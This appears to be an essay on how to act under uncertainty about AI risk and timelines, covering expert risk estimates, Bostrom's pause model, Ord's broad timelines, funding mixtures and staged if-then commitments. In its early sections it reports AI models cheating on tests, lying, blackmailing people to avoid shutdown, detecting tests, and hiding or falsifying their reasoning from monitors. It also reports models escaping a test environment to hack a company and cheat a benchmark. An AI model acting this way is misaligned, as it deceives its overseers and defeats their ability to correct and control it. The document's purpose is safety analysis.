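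In early 2024 he had estimated the chances of catastrophe from different stages of training. His estimate for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, was 5–10%, and by late 2025 he had lowered it to 1–5%. He had estimated a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, would bring out a misaligned character. Developers had since seen this happen, but only in forms they could easily detect, with models writing out their bad intentions in their reasoning. His highest estimate, 20–25%, was for reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where gathering money and influence helps a system succeed. Developers had done too little of this training to learn much about it.

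Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is more hopeful. Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had been worried in early 2025, when models from several companies cheated on programming tests, lied, and blackmailed people in experiments where they were about to be shut down. Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke misconduct and another judges the result. Its models' scores improved markedly between May and November 2025, and simple changes to the training data nearly eliminated behaviour like the blackmail.

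A model may score well only because it has noticed it is being tested. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that made the model much more aware of tests. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, so Leike thinks most of the improvement was real. But he describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He plans to build an AI that is about as good as people at alignment research, check its work while people still can, and have it work on the harder problem.

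Leike and Hubinger differ more in their optimism than on the facts, since both expect the real test to come when people can no longer check a system's work. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to *No, alignment isn’t solved* in the AI policy publication Transformer. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

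None of this distinguishes the intermediate scenario from a pessimistic one that looks optimistic. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence. The judgement about goals depends on the judgement about deception, which will get harder to make as models become more capable.

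By November 2026 some employees thought that point was close. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. One researcher in that report, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* (2026), warned that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Freedom Bunker's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), adds that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written false accounts of it for the people monitoring them. If so, the models had begun to show the harder-to-detect misalignment that Hubinger had not yet seen a year earlier. The sources are anonymous. Some thought developers could fix the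 problem, while others wanted training to stop.

Amodei wrote in September that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI, but that this did not mean halting. His position lies between the responses Anthropic set out in 2023 for its intermediate and near-pessimistic scenarios. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz judges that the company's approach suits problems that are difficult but within its reach, and that the outlook is grim if they are much harder. After more than three years of study, people with access to the strongest models still disagree about which of these is the case.

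### Evidence as a condition for regulation

Lawmakers can also learn more before they regulate. In 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, many academics, executives and politicians called for "evidence-based policy". Some meant that governments should not regulate against catastrophes until they had evidence that AI could cause them. An article in Transformer at the time conceded that nobody had yet seen AI help an amateur design a biological weapon or carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. It pointed out that the most convincing evidence would be a disaster, which is what the rules are supposed to prevent.

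A group of prominent researchers proposed reconciling the two concerns by having lawmakers decide in advance which evidence would justify which measure. If tests showed that a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, for instance, its developer would have to protect the model from theft and prevent even determined users from getting that advice. Until then, companies would only have to prepare a plan and test their models regularly. Sceptics would give up little by agreeing to this, because they expect that the evidence will never appear. Agreeing in advance also saves time. If legislators began work only after a dangerous ability appeared and took two years to pass a law, they might be too late.

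The article argued that opponents of regulation who are really waiting for evidence should be able to say what evidence would be enough. It said that those who refused were probably using the demand for evidence to forestall any regulation. However, it argued against writing particular thresholds into law yet, because nobody knew well enough which abilities to test for or how to test them.

How much evidence to demand depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. A government that won't act until it is 95% sure of a danger is treating needless regulation as 19 times as harmful as the danger. That may be reasonable for a minor harm but is hard to defend for a catastrophe. Critics have raised a similar complaint about a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill applies only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. Nathan Calvin, whose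 criticisms Mowshowitz lists, argues that it would also set an extremely high bar for the government to block the development or release of an AI system.

The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 by a panel of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared for the harm or no longer able to prevent it. The 2026 edition attributes the dilemma to a gap between how quickly AI systems change and how slowly evidence about their risks and possible remedies emerges. More research helps to the extent that it closes this gap, which a three-year study of a model that its developer will replace in six months would not do.

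### Early study or a late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which implies that developers should get much of their information late.

The reasoning starts from a model in which safety improves at a steady rate. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk that launching today would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The delay that gives people now alive the longest expected life is

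t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to about 19%. From a starting risk of 50%, that takes a little over nine years. At 19%, another year of work removes about two percentage points of risk, but about 2% of people would die of other causes that year who would have survived the launch.

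Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have the real thing, they can examine it, test it in confinement and use its abilities in their research, so he expects a "safety windfall". In one of his scenarios AGI is five years away, and safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the following year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. Nearly half of the risk that remains when AGI arrives is gone within sixteen months. Bostrom also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, that people discount the future by 3% a year, and that they are moderately averse to risk. Bostrom obtains these pauses for that scenario:

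| Risk if launched today | Best pause once AGI exists |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 9.4 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years |

If developers could also choose when AGI arrives, the best strategy in the model at a risk of 20% or 50% would be to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years, because safety work is more productive once AGI exists.

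A further version of the model adds tests. The decision-maker does not know the initial risk and considers seven levels from 1% to 99% equally likely. The system is tested each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The tests are weak signals, since a system with a 50% risk still passes half the time. But a decision-maker who can respond to the results always does better than one who fixes the length of the pause in advance. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. The gain in expected utility is small, between 0.06% and 3.6%, which Bostrom attributes partly to how infrequent and insensitive he made the tests.

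The model assumes that a more dangerous system fails its tests more often. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, a dangerous system would pass as often as a safe one, and testing would have no value. The model also assumes that all the catastrophic risk comes at launch, so during a pause people face ordinary causes of death but no risk from the AGI itself. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Freedom Bunker reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a benchmark.

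Competition also makes a long pause difficult. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that the lead is a few months, which is too short for most of the pauses in the table. Anything longer would need an agreement among competitors or governments. He also warns that pausing too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good.

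Other critics reject how the model counts benefits. It leaves out future generations, and Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* (2026) objects that it also reduces people's interests to the length and quality of their own lives, although many people would refuse any sizeable risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. Häggström, a mathematician who writes on AI risk, also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom notes that the risk can stand for the expected share of people who die, so under the basic model, killing 97% of humanity for certain would be acceptable if the other 3% then lived for 1,400 years.

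In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he regards this moral view as one component of a more plausible view, not as correct all things considered. He added that governments come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to weighing all future people equally. Readers also raised outcomes worse than death, such as permanent rule by whoever controls the AI, and asked why he had not given more weight to medical research as another way to extend lives. Bostrom agreed that progress on ageing would justify a longer wait. Each of these objections, if accepted, favours more caution before launch, but none shows whether safety research is more productive before or after AGI exists.

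Whether to study a risk early or wait to test the actual system depends on how long people need to act on what they learn. In the two-programme example, an early signal that was right 80% of the time was worth more than a perfect one that came late. A late test of the actual system may well be the better guide to adjusting that system, which its developer can do in weeks. But it is a poor time to learn that the tests themselves do not work, or that a treaty is necessary, since governments need years to negotiate one. Researchers can find out whether their tests detect planted faults long before AGI arrives, so the case for early study is strongest for these two questions.

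## The case for dividing effort across scenarios

A funder who doubts present estimates but cannot wait for better ones can pay for both near-term and long-horizon work. People who favour this option don't expect the dispute over timelines to end soon, but they think a sensible mix of work makes it matter much less who is right.

### Why the forecasts should be wide

The fullest case is Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, forecasts when AI will arrive that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. He chose such a high threshold because most plans have to produce results before AI reaches it. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

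One reason for such a wide forecast is that well-informed people keep disagreeing. Anyone confident in a narrow range of dates must think that equally informed people who disagree are very unlikely to have the better judgment, although between equals the other person does half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields, so nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence.

Individual forecasters are also unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for short timelines. In the forecast that Ord reproduces, the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly all mental work was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* has a similar spread, giving AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs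 by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Ord suspects that some of the apparent disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar forecasts. His own forecast, for example, fits both "it could happen within a few years" and "it will more likely take ten or twenty".

Ord had not changed his median or his interval when he recorded an interview in July 2026 (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). Other forecasts have since shortened sharply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in November that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They mean roughly a system so good that a company would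 rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Informed estimates still vary widely, but more of them now fall within the next few years than when Ord wrote.

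Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when only the crudest responses will be possible. He also warns politicians against choosing whichever credible date suits them. In Wiblin's interview, he compares their position to a town's near a volcano, where some experts think an eruption could come within a year and others expect it in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks to divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it prepares only to evacuate and the eruption takes ten years, it will have wasted time it could have spent building the earthworks.

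### What a five-year project loses

Ord gives only a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, which is about how long it takes to plan, write and publish a book and for people to read it. So there may be time for another book about risks to humanity, though he once thought there was not. Even if a late book is worth nothing, the project keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. It is a better choice than a quick project if, leaving timelines aside, it is worth more than 1.25 times as much.

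Ord thinks this discount often makes no difference to what people should do, because many people's best option is several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time once they take timelines into account. He points to AI governance, a field that one researcher was trying to found when Ord met him ten years ago and that now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also co-founded Giving What We Can, which began in 2009 and has more than 10,000 members who donate part of their income to effective charities. Both projects succeeded, and a fair estimate of what long projects are worth would also have to include the ones that failed.

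The discount also depends on the forecast. If someone gives a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, the long project has to be twice as good as the quick one, and at 80% it has to be five times as good. In July, Ord spoke of a loss of 20% or even 50%, which he considered small for a project with ten or a hundred times the impact.

The calculation also assumes that a successful project does as much good in an early scenario as in a late one. Suppose instead that work does three times as much good if AI comes early, and that a quick project helps in either case. At Ord's 20%, the quick project is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 = 1.4 units, while an equally good five-year project is still worth 0.8. The long project now has to be 1.75 times as good to match the quick one, rather than 1.25 times.

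### Extra weight for early scenarios

In a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk, Ord gave reasons to leave most direct research until later. In a survey of experts at the time, the median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Researchers working so far ahead could easily choose the wrong problem, or do slowly what better tools would later make easy. Ord called this nearsightedness and thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth of what it would be later.

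Other work benefits from an early start. Changing course does more good the sooner it happens, and earlier training is useful for more years. Recruits bring in more recruits, so an hour spent early on building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also requires a long series of steps that extra people cannot speed up, although Ord was less sure how much this mattered. He advised spending the next decade mainly on setting direction, building skills and growing the field, and doing more direct research in the decades after that. That decade is now over, so even on his original schedule the balance should be moving towards direct work.

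Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added an argument for doing some direct work early. If AI comes soon, only the people already available can help make it safe, and because there are few of them, each adds more than they would if AI came late, after many others had joined the field. Ord then added a note to his essay that accepted this as a reason to do early direct work as a hedge and said the effect could be large.

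Cotton-Barratt put the argument into a model. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he suggests, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done, so that each doubling of the work adds the same amount. The value of one more unit of work is then inversely proportional to the total that people will do before they need the solution. This gives

value of work for "soon" ÷ value of work for "later" = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

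where p is the probability of the scenario, n is how well aimed today's work on it would be, and r is the total work it will receive. "Soon" meant within twenty years of 2015, and "later" meant the fifty years after that. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3. Early AI was less than a quarter as likely as late AI on these figures, but extra work on it was about three times as valuable.

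This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes instead that the field grows exponentially, and that anyone who adds 1% to the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher from then on. The value of adding work to a scenario then depends on how much it has already received. The median estimate was that the late scenario had received three times as much work as the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

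He expected the truth to lie between the two results. Individual estimates of the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, enough to reverse the conclusion, and a different assumption about how fast returns diminish could also change it. He was more confident that neither kind of work is worth hundreds of times as much as the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often be better than a typical one in the other. He favoured separate efforts for each scenario over a single strategy meant to handle both.

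These estimates are over ten years old. Early AI now looks much more likely, which strengthens the case for preparing for it, but this case is also weakened by the fact that more people are preparing. Ord thinks governments and academics still do too little about early AI, while people who already specialise in AI safety may have moved from hedging against it to betting on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

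### Leverage on short, medium and long timelines

Leverage is the expected impact of a given effort if a particular scenario occurs. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, compares leverage across three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that people usually consider only how much they could reduce the risk of an AI takeover in each scenario. It says they should multiply that reduction by the value of the future without a takeover, because other things can still go wrong.

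Two Forethought researchers made separate estimates of that value. Each gave probabilities for four conditions that a near-best future would require and multiplied them. Each probability assumes no AI takeover and that the conditions above it in the table are met. The first researcher's figure comes first in each cell.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly all the world's resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
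| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and can reach bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as Forethought reports it | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The researchers differ about fivefold on how good the future will be in the 2027 scenario, but both think it will be better in the 2035 one, by 29% and 54%. They expect a greater risk of extreme concentration of power if AI comes very soon, and more influence for China and other authoritarian countries if it comes late. (The first researcher's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, which narrows the gap between 2035 and 2045 but doesn't change the order.)

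Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point on medium timelines would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on short timelines for the two to be equally valuable. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately would exceed that threshold, because the risk is higher on short timelines and fewer other people are working on it.

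Funders, by contrast, would find it hard to make good use of tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. On medium timelines they would have longer, and might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers that are as capable as human researchers and still under human control. Forethought therefore concludes that direct work against AI takeover has the most leverage on short timelines, and funding on medium ones. It tentatively favours long timelines for other work to improve the future, such as preventing coups, because the world is then more likely to avoid a takeover and benefit from that work.

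These comparisons leave out how likely each scenario is, so a funder still has to multiply leverage by probability. The researchers also describe many of their numbers as guesses and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. The short scenario now leaves only about a year, so fewer people can do something useful in the time remaining than when Forethought published the note.

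Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, weighs similar considerations and finds the reasons for focusing on shorter timelines a bit stronger. He suggests that people plan around the 30th percentile of their forecast, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. He calls this very simplistic, because in theory people should weigh the effects of their work across all possible dates.

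### Why diminishing returns favour a mixture

Uncertainty alone does not justify dividing effort. In the two-programme example, the near-term programme had an expected payoff of 5.8 and the long-horizon programme 8.0. If every unit of effort achieves as much as the last, a funder who gives half to each can expect 6.9, which is worse than putting everything into the long-horizon programme.

The result changes if returns diminish, as they do when the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities. Keep the credence of 0.4 in short timelines and the payoffs of 10 and 12 for a fully funded programme in the scenario it is meant for. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that neither programme is any use in the other scenario. If a share a of the effort goes to near-term work, let it yield 10√a if timelines are short, and let the rest yield 12√(1−a) if they are long. A quarter of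 the effort then achieves half of what all of it would. The expected payoff is

0.4 × 10√a + 0.6 × 12√(1−a) = 4√a + 7.2√(1−a)

The split is best when a little more effort would add the same expected payoff in either programme. This happens at a = 4² / (4² + 7.2²), or about 0.24, where the expected payoff is 8.24, compared with 7.2 for the best single bet, which puts everything into long-horizon work. By moving 24% of the effort, the funder gives up about 1.5 of the 12 available if timelines are long and gains about 4.9 if they are short.

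The funder could still expect 11.2 with perfect information, which is 4.0 more than the best single bet but only about 3.0 more than the best mixture. A funder who hedges therefore has less to gain from learning which scenario is real.

Hedging also makes it matter less who is right about timelines. The table shows how people with different credences would value the mixture they would consider best, the best single bet, and the 24% mixture.

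| Credence in short timelines | Best near-term share | Value of that mixture | Value of best single bet | Value of the 24% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10.85 | 10.80 | 9.93 |
| 25% | 7% | 9.34 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| 40% | 24% | 8.24 | 7.20 | 8.24 |
| 55% | 51% | 7.71 | 5.50 | 7.39 |
| 70% | 79% | 7.87 | 7.00 | 6.55 |

Someone at 25% would pick long-horizon work if they had to choose one programme, and someone at 55% would pick near-term work. But both would prefer the 24% mixture to their own favourite, so they can agree on it without settling their dispute. People at 10% or 70% would not accept it. The compromise works for moderate disagreement, but someone nearly certain that AI will transform the world in 2027 has little reason to join it.

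The best mixture also depends on how quickly returns diminish, as Cotton-Barratt warned. In the example, the near-term share would be about 36% with the logarithmic returns he assumed and zero with constant returns. The best mixture depends on leverage too. If the payoffs measured only reductions in takeover risk, and the future were worth 40% more in the long case, the best near-term share under the square-root formula would fall from 24% to about 14%.

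### When a share is too small to work

A research team may need a minimum number of people, and a campaign for a treaty may achieve nothing until it reaches the governments that would sign. The square-root formula assumes the opposite, that the first bit of effort is the most productive. Suppose near-term work achieves nothing with less than 40% of the effort. A funder who gives it 24% wastes that share, and the expected payoff falls to 6.3, below the 7.2 from long-horizon work alone. Giving near-term work the full 40% is still worthwhile, because it raises the expected payoff to 8.1. But if each programme needed more than half of the effort, the funder could run only one and should choose the long-horizon programme. The objection is therefore serious for a small funder with a single budget, but weaker for the field as a whole, which can support several programmes large enough to work.

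In his interview with Wiblin, Ord proposes that people specialise. He thinks governments and the AI safety community should make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible AI arrival date, but individuals need not prepare for all of them. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior post should not give it up because AI might come first. Delaney likewise suggests that staff at leading AI developers focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

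This works only if people know roughly what everyone else is doing. Suppose a funder in the example controls a tenth of all effort and everyone else is doing long-horizon work. That funder should put the whole tenth into near-term work, because the near-term total would still be below 24%. If others were already devoting half of all effort to near-term work, the same funder should put the whole tenth into long-horizon work.

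Fear of looking foolish can distort these choices in either direction. Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that people would avoid preparing for early AI because they would probably look as if they had wasted their time. Ord now worries that people avoid long projects because they can imagine regretting them if AI makes the work obsolete. In both cases, doing the work may have been the right choice given what people knew when they made it.

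Some would still give near-term work a larger share because more of it stays useful if AI comes later. People who study today's systems in case AI comes soon also form a research community that can turn to other problems if it doesn't, whereas researchers who are still being trained when AI arrives can do little to help. But some long-term work must start now to be ready in ten years. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He wrote that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback if AI takes longer. A group of specialised projects can avoid both problems, which a single project rarely can.

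Money and researchers can be divided across scenarios, but some decisions are all-or-nothing. A government can pay for better safety tests while it prepares for a treaty, but eventually it has to sign the treaty or refuse. Ord supports both a moratorium on superintelligence and a broad portfolio of work, while Narayanan and Kapoor would oppose the moratorium. All three could still agree to fund much of the same research.

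## The case for staged commitments with predefined triggers

A government that must eventually sign or refuse a treaty can choose when to decide, and it can announce beforehand which evidence would make it sign. In a staged commitment, the decision-maker starts with steps that make sense on present beliefs, names the observations that would call for stronger ones, and settles now what those stronger steps will be. Supporters hope to avoid both the inaction of waiting to learn more and the risk of committing fully today. They draw on the economics of irreversible decisions and the experience of engineers who plan flood defences for a climate they cannot predict.

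### What an irreversible step gives up

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and an article Claude Henry published the same year identified a cost that ordinary cost-benefit analysis left out. *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the simplest version of the argument. An authority can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development in the first period is permanent, but if the authority preserves the land, it can choose again in the second period, when it will know what each use is worth.

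Write B₂(0, θ) for the second-period benefit of preserved land and B₂(1, θ) for that of developed land, where θ stands for whatever the authority does not yet know. An analyst who settles everything today, using averages, values the second period at the larger of the two average benefits. An authority that waits can take the larger benefit in each case. The difference is the option value:

option value = E[max(B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ))] − max(E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)])

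Option value is never negative, and it does not depend on risk aversion. Its formula is the same as that for the value of perfect information, but only an authority that has not yet developed the land can gain that value. Fisher therefore describes option value as a conditional value of information. Postponing a decision has this value only if the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime and still be free to respond to it.

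Suppose a university offers the funder in the two-programme example an inducement worth 1 unit to sign an irrevocable contract to run the long-horizon programme. On present beliefs, running the programme is worth 8.0 without the contract and 9.0 with it. A funder who stays free can use the prompt 80% signal and expect 9.48, so it should refuse. The signal is worth 1.48 to a funder who has refused, but refusing is worth only 0.48 more than signing. Fisher treated the environmental measure of option value as equivalent to one that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had developed for business investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. The environmental measure is the value of learning once the land has been preserved (here 1.48), and the Dixit–Pindyck measure is the net value of preserving it (here 0.48). The Dixit–Pindyck measure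 is the one to compare with the cost of staying flexible.

The economists' model contains one irreversible act. In AI policy it is less clear which act that is, since continuing and halting can both be hard to undo. Option value favours the course that leaves more useful choices open, but people's existing views of the danger influence which course they think that is.

Organisations have reason to fix their response in advance because they take months or years to prepare one, and they need the agreement of people who may dispute the evidence once they see what they could lose by acting on it. Option value does not explain why anyone should commit early, since an ideal Bayesian could keep every option open and choose correctly when the evidence arrived.

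### Signposts and lead times

Planners call uncertainty "deep uncertainty" when experts cannot agree on the probabilities. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how water engineers plan under it. They begin with low-regret measures that keep later options open, and sketch several sequences of larger measures that could follow. Each measure has a tipping point at which it stops meeting its objective, for instance when the sea rises beyond what a barrier can hold back. The next measure takes time to study, approve and build, so planners subtract this lead time from the date of the tipping point to find the last safe moment to decide on it.

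Planners anticipate tipping points by tracking signposts, which are indicators such as sea level or the cost of flood damage. A trigger is a critical value of a signpost. Indicators of outside change, such as sea level, usually move earlier and contain less noise than indicators of how well the defences perform. But officials find the performance indicators more convincing because they concern the harm officials are responsible for preventing. Haasnoot and colleagues judge a signpost by whether it is measurable and reliable, gives warning in time, convinces decision-makers, and connects to an institution that can act.

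A weak signal does not have to trigger the full response. When the Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood defences, saw signs that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed, it commissioned more research but did not change its construction schedule.

London's plan, Thames Estuary 2100, has run long enough to show that the method corrects itself. The plan benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of homes, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency, which manages flood risk in England, checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* explains that the planners drew up four packages of measures to carry out over the century. They could speed up or slow down each package as the sea rose,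 and they defined in advance the points at which someone would have to choose.

In 2021 the agency published the key findings of its ten-year monitoring review: sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over recent decades, and climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster. The update that followed moved several deadlines, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out:

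| Decision or work | Plan of 2012 | Plan of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade defences upstream of the Thames Barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Decide how to replace or upgrade the barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

The chosen barrier option has to be working by 2070, so the agency now allows thirty years between choosing it and having it in operation. The agency had seen the threat change, and it had also underestimated its own lead times. A new economic review put the costs and benefits of all the barrier options much closer together, so the agency stopped favouring two of them. It will keep every option open until the decision.

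This method is harder to apply to AI. Many of the forecasts that the plan would have to respond to are shorter than a five-year review cycle. A tide gauge directly measures the water level that threatens London, but no comparable instrument exists for the approach of transformative AI. AI companies can also change what they build and publish in response to a trigger, whereas a flood plan's triggers don't affect the sea level.

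Some researchers want governments to use the method anyway. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that states still prepare by ranking risks by likelihood and impact, which fails for unfamiliar dangers. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. With predefined thresholds, governments can decide in advance who will act and how, without having to predict when action will be needed.

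However, planning a response in advance does not ensure that a government can carry it out. In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues assessed 13 things a government might need to do in an AI emergency, such as shutting down a deployed model. They judged that without preparation a government could not do most of them fast enough. Some scenarios in which people lost control of an AI system required as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. At most two people rated each one, so the numbers are only indicative.

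### The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment applies the same idea to a single AI model. A developer promises to have stated protections in place if the model reaches a stated capability, and to delay release or further development if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explained their parts in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Very few people know how to make such weapons, and hardly any of them want to. A model with that knowledge could supply it to anyone who wanted to make them.

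Karnofsky calls the stated capability a tripwire. In the example, a model reaches it when it could advise a malicious person with no relevant training so well that the person would have a substantial chance of success, such as 10%. A sequel, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposes criteria for choosing tripwires. There should be a plausible account of how the capability leads to very large harm, with either a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. The capability should also be one that might arrive fairly soon and is difficult to protect against, since developers can take an easy precaution now. Karnofsky's six candidates include help for state weapons programmes, much cheaper mass persuasion, faster discovery of software vulnerabilities, and the automation of AI research itself.

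A tripwire describes what a model could bring about, so developers also need a way to test whether a model has reached it. The ideal experiment would give some untrained volunteers the model and others only ordinary sources, then count how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run this experiment, because success would produce a real weapon. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert play the part of the model, which shows where people need help and produces transcripts for building quicker tests. The cheapest method, and the most common in 2024, was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

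Cheap tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is very unlikely to be a competent adviser, but one that passes may still be far from competent. The tests therefore stop being informative once models do well on them. For that stage, Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passed, no practical test could show that it was safe, and the developer should act as if the model had reached the tripwire.

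Testers can underestimate a model that might do better with different prompts, extra training or more tools, or overestimate one that does well only because it memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the tripwire is near rather than when the model has clearly crossed it. This gives the developer time to prepare, as lead time does in a flood plan.

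The protections in the example have to stop determined users from getting the advice and terrorist groups from stealing the model. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can undo its training to refuse such requests, so the weights need secure storage. The developer can test the safeguards on use by hiring a team to attack them, and accept them only if the team fails. A developer that cannot provide these protections should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

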